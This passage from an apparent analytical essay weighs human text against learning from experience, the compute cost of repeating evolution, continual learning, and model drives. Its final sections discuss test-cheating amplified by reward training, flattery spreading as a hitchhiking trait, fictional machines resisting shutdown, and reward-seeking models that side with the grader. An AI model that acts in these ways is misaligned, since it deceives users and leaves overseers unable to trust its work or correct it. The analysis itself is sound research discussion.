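Hafner and colleagues' result also weakens one argument for text, Karpathy's claim that a network with billions of weights needs a richer signal than reward. DreamerV3 got a richer signal from its own experience. Its performance depended mostly on learning to represent and predict what it saw, and reward did less to shape its internal representations. Sutton similarly told Patel that agents learn from all their sensations and that reward is a small but crucial part of the data. So a dense signal can come from predicting the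 world as well as from predicting people, provided that the agent can act in the world often and easily.

Hafner later returned to human data, partly because robots often can't learn by practising in the real world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that letting a partly trained robot do this can be slow and unsafe. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without touching the real game during training. It learned a world model from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model. Getting diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it from recorded data alone.

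### Is Go a special case?

Go suits learning from scratch unusually well. A player has at most 362 choices per turn, including passing. A computer can apply the rules exactly, so the program can search ahead without playing a real game. It can play millions of games against itself in a few days, always facing an opponent as good as it is. StarCraft can also run on many computers at once, but it has vastly more possible actions. Two random players would seldom finish a game, because winning means destroying every enemy building.

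Karpathy doubts that AlphaZero shows what is possible elsewhere. He considers Go a simple, closed environment and, algorithmically, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". He is right about AlphaGo Zero's method. Silver and colleagues say it applies most directly to two-player games where both sides see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Office work, by contrast, has no exact rules to simulate and no final score that everyone accepts.

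Patel raised a related problem with Sutton and credited it to the philosopher Toby Ord. DeepMind's later game-playing systems used a general method to train specialists, with separate training for each game. Sutton replied that the method itself is general and that the developers had never tried to make one agent for all the games. That may be true, but a language model starts with some competence at thousands of tasks, and nobody has produced comparable breadth by self-play.

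Sutton also argues that the world is so big and messy that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and very little of that is in any text. This is a strong reason for agents to keep learning after they start work, but a much weaker reason to start them from random weights, because an employee who can already read and write will learn about the clients faster.

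The three games suggest that human data is most valuable when a random agent almost never succeeds and practice takes a lot of resources. Better simulators, including learned ones like Dreamer's, should make human data less valuable by reducing the resources practice takes. It is therefore reasonable to think that training from scratch will eventually overtake starting from human data, but this could happen decades later in some subjects than in others. If an agent trained from scratch in Minecraft matched Video PreTraining's 20% using an ordinary mouse and keyboard, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's view.

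### Do researchers get locked in?

In 2019, Sutton gave three reasons why human knowledge and computation tend to conflict. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. They also become psychologically committed to their approach. Finally, human knowledge tends to make methods more complicated, so they benefit less from additional computation.

The psychological explanation fits these games poorly. DeepMind stopped using human games in Go less than two years after beating Lee Sedol with a program trained on them, then used human games again for StarCraft. Timothy Lillicrap co-wrote the papers on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, which alternate between using no human data and relying on it. These researchers seem to have chosen whatever suited the problem.

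They also had little to lose by changing direction, since the first AlphaGo Zero took only three days to train. An AI company has much more to lose, because it has built its data, software and staff around pretraining. Its incentives could also keep it on that path even if it made no psychological mistake. In Go, the network trained on human moves was ahead for less than a day. If a general-purpose system trained from scratch would lag behind language models for ten years, a company that sells models would find it hard to wait, even if it expected the new system to win eventually. Sutton's worry about lock-in is therefore more convincing for today's language models than for the games he uses as examples.

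Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly is too strong. He chose his 2019 examples from fields where general methods had already won. Human data was critical to AlphaStar, which DeepMind published in the same year, and nothing in the AlphaStar experiments suggests that leaving the data out would have been better.

### Does pretraining follow the lesson?

According to Karpathy, researchers at the leading AI companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve with more computing power and no further ingenuity. They assume language models are the prime example, and Karpathy was amused that Sutton wasn't so sure.

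Sutton told Patel that language models are in some ways a classic case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also put in a lot of human knowledge, and he expects them to scale only "up to the limits of the Internet". Adding more knowledge improves them, which feels good to the people doing it. If systems that learn from experience then overtake them, he will count that as another instance of the lesson.

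Karpathy distinguishes between following the bitter lesson "platonically" and following it "practically". The platonic ideal is a single algorithm that developers could turn on and leave to learn from the world. Language models fall well short of that because people shape every stage of their training. But Karpathy thinks they may follow the lesson in practice, at least compared with most earlier AI, because developers can improve them by adding compute and data without changing the method much.

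The practical standard is more useful for choosing what to build now. In each of Sutton's examples, the method based on human knowledge lost to an alternative that worked, and researchers can't switch to an algorithm nobody has invented. The ideal is still useful for deciding what to research, because it draws attention to the parts of the process that depend on people and may stop improving.

Amodei cares less about where the learning signal comes from. In February 2026 he told Patel about "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017 and regards as basically the same idea as Sutton's. In it he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including the amount of computing, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can "scale to the moon". He said that predicting text and achieving goals for reward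 are both such objectives.

On this view, a company can scale up both imitation and experience instead of choosing between them. But Amodei's list includes the quantity of data, and predicting human text can keep improving a model only while there is enough text worth predicting. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but it needs a supply of tasks that can be scored reliably.

### How long can human text last?

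If a developer doubles its training data every year, a tenfold error in the estimated supply of usable human text changes the date the text runs out by only a little over three years. For example, a developer starting with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would reach the limit in 3.3 years if the supply were ten times that amount, and in 6.6 years if it were a hundred times.

Computing can grow faster than text because the computation for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer who increases both tenfold can use about a hundred times as much computing. Beyond that point, additional computing has to go into something else, such as larger models or more passes through the same text.

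In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues found that their Minecraft imitator could benefit from 30 passes through its videos, although its predictions of the hired players' actions began to get worse after seven. Video is a large source of new data. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4's world model can get most of its knowledge from videos that don't record the players' actions, and needs only a small amount of video that does. People still choose what to film, but a video shows what happened next in the world, so it is closer than a written description to the evidence Sutton wants.

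In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" at Anthropic, but he gave no figures and has a commercial interest in the answer. Such gains are consistent with Sutton's account, since he expects human knowledge to help before progress levels off. His case would be stronger if pretraining plateaued while systems that learn from experience alone kept improving.

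Amodei also said that Anthropic sees the same kind of scaling in reinforcement learning, across many kinds of tasks. On mathematics contests, for instance, scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so every further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. Developers may therefore move most of their computing from pretraining to learning from experience well before they run out of text, because it improves models more for the same money. They could still start from a model trained on text.

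## Can a starting point be built without human text?

Developers who move most of their computing into reinforcement learning could still start from a text-trained model, but whether they should depends on the alternatives. Evolution produced good starting points without any text, so in principle developers could repeat that process. They could also search only for a better learning rule, pretrain a network on computer-generated data, or let a system learn from its own experience from the start.

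### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation evolution used, as one of several guides to how much training an AI system that transforms the economy would take. The estimate multiplies the time since nervous systems first appeared by the combined computing rate of all the nervous systems alive at any one time.

Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal with neurons was probably tiny, so the estimate treats it as a nematode worm whose nervous system does 10,000 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at once, the total is

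10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation.

Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would match evolution in about 20 years. But much of the growth has come from buying more chips, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending for two decades. With a fixed budget, they would have to wait for better hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the wait would be about 96 years.

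Progress in AI doesn't always need bigger training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

### Why the estimate could be far too high

Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution's selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Cotra adds that animal populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

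Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Cutting Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves a training run 2 billion times the size of Grok 4's, and cutting it by 10 leaves one 20,000 times the size. A cut of 25 can't be right, because it would leave about ten seconds of work for one modern graphics processor.

Cotra cites AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, as evidence that engineers can be more efficient than evolution. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, less than the computation in one second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. But it began by imitating people, whose brains evolution had already shaped, so the comparison overstates how well engineers do when they start from nothing. DreamerV3 is better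 evidence because it learned Minecraft without examples of human play.

Two of Cotra's other estimates assume that engineers can skip much of evolution's work:

| What the estimate is based on | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| The same, allowing for less efficient methods | 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| A search for rules that would fit in a human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million times |
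| All nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |

Cotra raised the lifetime figure about a thousandfold partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that engineers would have to supply another way. The genome estimate assumes that researchers could search for a compact set of rules for growing a network, as evolution did, instead of setting every connection. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such rules, since each of the 750 million adjustable numbers would have to control millions of operations at every step. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed "genomes" don't solve this problem, because the researchers got them by training the large network first.

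### Why it could be far too low

Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation would have to compute those as well. Running Minecraft takes about 500 billion operations per second, while simulating a realistic planet with an atmosphere might be far beyond any current supercomputer.

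One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replied that animals might not need a complicated world, and that playing simple games for an enormously long time might be enough. The computing required depends heavily on how many animals can share a world. A single copy of Minecraft shared by all the animals would add almost nothing to the total. But one copy takes 50 million times as much computing as one of Cotra's worms, so giving each worm its own would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which would keep the computing required down.

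Cotra's figure also covers only one attempt, which might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Any intelligent beings that evolved would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how often it does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected compute is 10⁴¹/p FLOP.

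How much this should worry us depends on how to reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, and so for theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Some people object that this settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The main alternatives require evidence from the history of life, such as whether similar abilities evolved separately in different animals. Shulman and Bostrom find that this history rules out many particular ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but that it could still be extremely hard.

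The errors could be this large in either direction, so 10⁴¹ is a poor forecast of the compute needed to build a starting point without human text. It does show that nobody can simply copy evolution. Developers need a vastly more efficient method, which will probably look very different from evolution.

### Searching only for a learning rule

An outer loop takes much less compute if it searches only for a way of learning and leaves the rest to the inner loop. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a loop in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Researchers normally write the rule that updates an agent after each stretch of experience, but Oh and colleagues used a second neural network as the rule. This network took in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent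 then adjusted its weights to come closer to those targets.

Many agents used this rule to learn different games at the same time. The outer loop calculated how small changes to the rule network would have affected the agents' later rewards, then adjusted the network to increase those rewards. The researchers didn't fix the meaning of some of the agents' predictions, so the outer loop could also determine what was worth predicting.

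A rule discovered on 57 Atari video games did better on those games than the best rules people had designed, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also beat established methods on a set of games not used in the search. Another rule, discovered in 103 environments, did even better on unfamiliar tests, so the search seems to benefit from variety.

Sutskever thinks evolution similarly gave people a better way of learning rather than a lot of knowledge. The outer loop used gradients where evolution uses selection, which helps explain why it needed a manageable amount of compute. But each new agent still started from random weights, and most of these games award points often enough for an unskilled player to learn something. A better learning rule helps an agent learn more from each reward, but it doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

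### Evolution strategies

Other researchers train language models with evolution strategies, which adjust the weights by trial and error. A program makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

change in weights = (step size / Nσ) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's score, and σ sets the size of the noise. The program doesn't calculate a gradient through the network, so it can use any score. But if every copy scores zero, the sum is zero and the weights don't change, just as with the policy gradient.

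In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method on language models with billions of weights. With only about 30 copies at a time, they got better results than standard reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number game. That is surprisingly few for so many weights. It probably works because pretraining has already brought the weights close to many good settings, so the experiment is further evidence for the value of a pretrained start.

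*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, also from 2025, went further and trained a small language model from random weights without gradients. Evolution strategies can replace the procedure that sets the weights, but someone still has to choose what to score, and here the researchers chose the prediction of human text.

### Pretraining on generated data

In a 2025 position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Seungwook Han and colleagues propose replacing imitation with reinforcement learning. They gave language models simple programming tasks in obscure languages, and the models did badly on problems they could have solved in a familiar language. They concluded that next-token prediction ties reasoning too closely to the text a model has seen. They would instead train a network from random weights on artificial tasks that gradually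 get harder, then transfer its reasoning to natural language. The network would look up facts in a separate memory, much like Karpathy's cognitive core.

Starting with easy tasks is a sensible way to address the cold-start problem, as the experiments with maps showed. It is harder to show that a network which learned to reason on artificial puzzles can use that skill on a legal question or a broken program. Han and colleagues offer this transfer as a hypothesis.

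There is better evidence for the more modest idea of training a network on generated data first and human text afterwards. Michael Hu and colleagues tried this in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one, every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket, and pairs of different types can overlap. To predict the next bracket, a network has to keep track of which earlier ones are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence when the verb arrives. With this preparation, a model with a billion weights needed a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss on natural language. Some of the attention heads that formed during training on brackets remained important for grammar.

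In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Dan Lee, Han and colleagues trained a model on cellular automata before training it on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. The researchers generated many different rules, so the model could predict the next state well only by working out the current rule from earlier states, which is practice in learning from context. After 164 million tokens of this, the model learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast. This helped more than initial training on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

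These results support the view that pretraining partly teaches a general way of using context, which a model can learn without human text. But they don't come close to removing the need for text. A saving of one third makes a given supply of text go 1.5 times as far. A developer that doubles its training data every year would therefore run out about seven months later, assuming the saving is just as large for the biggest models. A model also can't learn the boiling point of water or the meaning of "invoice" from grids of cells, so it still has to learn such things from people or from the world.

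A claim to have trained a model without human data may cover only part of its training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent programming problems and try to solve them, with a computer checking the answers. The model improved at both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people. But the "zero" applies only to this later training. The model had been pretrained on human text, so it could already read, write code and recognise what a reasonable problem looks like.

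Sutton rejects generated data more broadly. In his conversation with Sequoia Capital, he called it "a big mistake" because any program people write to generate data describes a tiny world compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and now co-founder with him at Oak Lab, added that people have to decide which generated data is good. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, for example, experts would first have to work out what data it needs, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could discover this without them.

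This is a good objection to using simulations to describe the world, but it applies less to brackets and cellular automata, which Hu, Lee and their colleagues didn't use for that purpose. Still, people chose those sources and judged them by how much they helped with human text. Sutton and Javed also accept that an agent can learn from a simulator, as long as it builds the simulator from its own experience and corrects it when the world turns out differently.

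### Learning from experience throughout

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton set out their alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and to act on the world directly as well as through words. Rewards should also come from the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fitter might be rewarded based on their heart rate and hours of sleep, with the user's feedback determining which measurements count. Agents should also plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world, not only by reasoning as people do, because a system that copies human thought may copy its mistakes.

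Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs from people, then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports their claim that data from experience will far exceed human data. But because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it doesn't show that an agent can learn without human data. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

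In his interview with Patel, Sutton described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a world model, and a perception component that works out the agent's current situation from what it senses.

Patel asked how such an agent could learn to build a start-up, which might pay off only after ten years. Sutton answered with temporal difference learning, a method he helped to develop, in which the agent learns from changes in its own estimates. Leaving out a factor that makes distant rewards count for less, the signal at each step is

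signal = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Taking an opponent's piece in chess brings no reward, but it raises the estimated chance of winning, so the signal is positive and training makes the move more likely.

This doesn't remove the cold start. In the ten-choice task, an untrained value function might rate every situation at zero, so the signal would be zero until the agent had made all ten choices correctly once. After that, the last situation before the reward would gain some value, then the one before it, and so on backwards. A founder who has never sold a company knows that signing a first customer is good news, mostly because other people have built companies and talked about it. An agent without human knowledge would need some other way to learn that.

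Sutton told Patel that part of an agent's reward should come from understanding its surroundings better. This reward would give a new agent something to learn before it has achieved anything. It would help most where the agent can explore quickly and safely, and running a start-up allows neither.

### Keeping a network able to learn

An agent that learns throughout its life also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it has already learned. Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example causes this. The coding company Cursor avoids the problem with its autocomplete model by collecting data from many users and making one update from all of it. This method doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something that nobody else needs.

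Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and told Sequoia Capital that the cure has two parts. Normally, all the weights in a network share one step size, which sets how far each moves in response to its gradient. Sutton would give each weight its own, and have the agent learn these step sizes as well:

change in weight i = −(step size i) × (gradient for weight i)

In a method Richard Sutton published in 1992, each weight has its own step size, which grows when corrections keep moving the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out. With this method, most weights in a trained network would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that needed to change.

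The other part is a supply of new units (the network's artificial neurons). Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, and Sutton thinks a network gradually loses the variety they provide. The continual backprop algorithm therefore keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones, and further training determines which of them are useful.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested continual backprop in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave networks thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, the networks got worse and worse at learning new tasks, and ended up no better than a simple linear model. With continual backprop, they kept learning well. The experiment measured whether a network could still learn new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones,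 so it doesn't show that forgetting can be fixed.

If learned step sizes work at scale, the outer loop would run within a single lifetime. The agent would learn about the world and, at the same time, which parts of its network should change quickly. Javed said that many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but trained their systems on many separate problems. He and Sutton want an agent to learn this from one continuous stream.

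They have further to go with abstraction. A person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight, not about each muscle movement on the way to the airport, and the agent would have to discover such units for itself. MuZero learned a model of its games and searched ahead with it, so Sutton's claim that nobody in the field has yet learned a model of the world and then planned with it is too strong. Javed's narrower version is easier to defend, because MuZero looks ahead one move at a time and doesn't invent larger steps.

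Sutton also told Patel that researchers have no good automatic way to make learning in one situation carry over well to another. He was criticising today's deep learning, but his own agent would need such a method even more, because it would have no large body of text to make up for generalising badly.

Sutton and Javed hope to make continual learning far better within a couple of years. Their longer-term goal is a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current memory chips but could be feasible in five to ten years.

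### Paying for the start once

Sutton expects developers to copy agents that have already learned from experience, so they would pay for learning from scratch only once. He told Patel that this saving would be "much more important than trying to learn from people". If learning from scratch cost 100 times as much as pretraining, but 100 generations of systems could build on it, the cost per generation would be the same as pretraining each one separately.

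However, developers have to pay the whole cost before they can make the first copy, so copying doesn't help if they can't afford to build the starting point at all. Repeating evolution at the cost Cotra estimates would be impossible even if a billion companies could share the result. Copying is a good argument for methods that cost perhaps a hundred or a thousand times as much as pretraining, provided somebody knows they will work.

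A starting point may also not last for 100 generations. Javed doubts that developers could simply start updating an existing language model with the new algorithms, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He would train a new foundation model instead. An agent that learned from experience could also need replacing if researchers later found a better design. Its successor might have to start again or learn by imitating the older agent.

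Copies could also gather experience in parallel. Ten thousand robots could get ten thousand years of practice in one year, which would make up for the slowness of the real world if they could combine what they learned. Nobody knows how well combining it would work for agents whose weights have changed in different ways. Sutton raised the possibility but worried that an agent absorbing knowledge from another copy might take in something that changes or destroys it.

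None of this requires the first agent to avoid human text. Companies already copy text-trained models for millions of users, and if those models could keep learning, their developers could also pay for pretraining only once. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is about not letting models learn afterwards.

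## What drives does a mind trained on text and reward have?

Developers who build later systems from an existing model copy its tendencies along with its abilities. Evolution gave animals both. A zebra that can run within an hour of birth also needs to fear lions. If pretraining takes the place of evolution, either it supplies motives as well as abilities, or later training supplies the motives.

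A drive here means a tendency to steer towards the same kind of outcome in many different situations. Researchers can test for one by changing the situation and watching what the system does, without deciding whether it feels anything. Sutton thinks predicting text gives a model no goals, but today's models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and it is less clear how that training affects their drives.

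### Commercial evolution

Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, a short essay from November 2025, lists the pressures that shaped animals and language models, and the tendencies he expects from each:

| | Pressure | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Staying alive in a dangerous physical world | Self-preservation |
| | Natural selection | Seeking power, status and mates; fear, anger and disgust |
| | Life in groups | Forming bonds and alliances, working out what others think |
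| | Having to explore | Curiosity and play |
| Language models | Predicting human text | Imitating anyone who appears in the data |
| | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | Guessing what the task is, in order to collect the reward |
| | Tests of which version brings users back each day | Flattery and seeking approval |

He concludes that biological evolution shaped language models much less than "commercial evolution" did. Because most of the training signal still comes from text, he sees imitation as the original behaviour and everything else as something developers add to it. He also uses the comparison to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal may die if it fails at any one of many tasks, so evolution favours general competence. Models face no comparable threat when they miscount the letters in a word.

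The tendencies in the table are inferred from pressures, and Karpathy offers no experiments. His claim that a model "deeply craves an upvote" goes further than the argument allows. Selecting for answers that users like will make such answers more common, but a model could produce them out of habit and not seek approval in other ways when those habits stop working. The two halves of the table also overlap, because people who feared death and wanted status wrote the training text. Karpathy admits that this makes language models a confusing example of non-animal intelligence.

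### Reward signals in the genome

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected the signals that train a brain. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*, that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may instead have built many objectives for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development, in which case the genome would contain something like a curriculum.

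Marblestone draws on Byrnes, who thinks the cortex starts with no useful content. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which resembles a network with random initial weights, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that guide learning.

This division raises a problem that Sutskever had put to Patel. People feel ashamed when someone they respect thinks badly of them, but evolution couldn't know who those people would be, or which neurons would come to represent them. Marblestone illustrates Byrnes's answer with spiders:

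1. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. If something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
2. Another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
3. This predictor takes its input from the learning subsystem, which has formed concepts such as "spider" from experience.
4. When someone says "there's a spider on your back", the concept activates the predictor, and the listener is alarmed without seeing anything.

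The genome needs to specify only the crude detector and a way of learning to predict its output, so this design would take up little of the genome's 0.8 gigabytes. The reactions would extend to new situations because the learned concepts do. Similar detectors for friendliness or social status could therefore attach feelings to people and institutions that did not exist when the detectors evolved.

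Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and says it is hard to name the next experiment that would test it. If he is right, pretraining leaves out something that neither more facts nor a better learning rule would provide. The nearest equivalent to an animal's steering subsystem in a language model's training is the grader, the program that scores the model's attempts. But a grader often judges only the final result and is no longer used once training ends, whereas a steering subsystem works throughout an animal's life. Any drives that a finished model has must therefore be in its weights.

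### A man who couldn't choose his socks

Sutskever gave Patel an example of what might go wrong without built-in signals. He remembered reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution hardcoded emotions to modulate the human value function, a person's running estimate of how well things are going.

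He thinks emotions are useful because they are simple. Most evolved in our mammal ancestors, but their simplicity lets them work in a very broad range of situations, including modern life. They can also mislead people, as hunger does, if it counts as an emotion, where food is abundant.

One case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and an injury that removes emotion may damage other abilities too. The example also seems partly inconsistent with Sutskever's claim in the same interview that a system can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, "just more slowly". Slowness explains the hours the man spent choosing socks, but not his bad financial decisions, unless he would eventually have made good ones.

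Patel asked whether pretraining might already supply such a value function. Sutskever thought it could, but didn't think this was obvious. Text contains many judgements that people made before they knew the outcome. For example, chess commentators call a move a blunder long before the game ends, and people write about plans they have begun to regret. A model can learn to predict these judgements, and Patel pointed out that developers already use language models as judges in training, where they serve as a kind of value function.

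The patient shows why that might not be enough. He could presumably still have described what a sensible person would feel about a risky investment, but that knowledge no longer guided his choices. A base model may similarly have plenty of knowledge about emotions and no reason to act on it. The comparison is limited because a language model uses the same weights to predict a judgement and to choose its next action, so reinforcement learning can connect the two. Models that finish software projects and prove theorems evidently don't get stuck on every small decision. But they might lack a signal that stays reliable in situations their training did not cover, where Sutskever thinks simple emotions work best.

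### Drives copied from text

Human writing is full of people who fear death, want power or protect their friends, so a model has to represent how such people behave in order to predict the text. If a user asks a base model to continue a story about a machine whose owners plan to switch it off, the machine may well resist, as machines in stories often do. Natural selection gave people the motive to survive, and the model learned the pattern from what they wrote, without ever having to survive anything itself.

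Knowing that a system learned by prediction doesn't tell us what it will pursue. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people predict their next sensory input at the same level that a language model predicts tokens. This rebuts the argument that models can't have drives because they only predict tokens, but it isn't evidence that they do have drives. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a base model can continue a coward's diary as well as a hero's.

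A copied motive matters more if later training settles on one character, or persona, that then appears in most conversations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean mostly the high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas and that influence which tokens it chooses. Rewarding an answer may also strengthen these features. For example, if a model fixes a bug while simulating a conscientious engineer, training could make it more conscientious elsewhere, but if it only gets the tests to pass while simulating someone who cuts corners, training could strengthen that character instead. The mix of characters the model starts with matters because reward can act only on those it tries.

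Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* concerns this mixture, meaning the safety-relevant tendencies that a model has acquired by the time heavy reinforcement learning begins. One of the effects it illustrates is that the rich get richer, which follows from the policy gradient. If a policy has a separate adjustable score for each strategy, the expected push on a strategy's score is

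push = probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts, cheats to pass the tests in 5%, and fails in 75%. If the grader can't detect cheating, honest solutions and cheats both earn a reward of 1, but training reinforces honest solutions four times as strongly because they occur four times as often. By the time only 1% of attempts fail, about 97% are honest and 2% are cheating. If the starting rates of honesty and cheating had been swapped, about 97% of attempts would have ended up cheating.

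On this simple account, text that makes a model slightly more honest at the start could make it much more honest at the end. But this assumes that honesty and cheating always earn the same reward. On tasks that are too hard for the model, only cheating earns any reward, so training will reinforce it even if the model rarely tries it.

Gandhi and colleagues showed that further pretraining on text with many examples of checking and backtracking can change how much a model improves when it is trained with reward. Checking one's work is a habit rather than a motive, but the policy gradient acts on both in the same way.

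### Traits that nobody rewarded

Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that the grader never scores, if the trait tends to occur in successful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking, and show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that we can judge from the prompt and answer alone,

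change in average trait level = covariance(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and every wrong one by 0.8. Flattering answers then make up

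0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 52%

of the total, although the grader checked only correctness. If none of the answers had been flattering, the covariance would have been zero and flattery could not have spread. In evolutionary terms, pretraining supplies much of the variation on which reward acts.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In most conditions, each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the equation closely tracked changes in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

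The equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities, so this result mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. It doesn't forecast which traits will happen to accompany success. It is still useful for monitoring, because a developer who measures a worrying trait during training can find out whether selection is making it more common. (The paper's biological illustration, the very long tail of the male widowbird, is less apt. Males with artificially lengthened tails won more mates, so selection acted on the tails directly.)

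### Siding with the grader

The most worrying drive that reward could create is an interest in the grader. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed.

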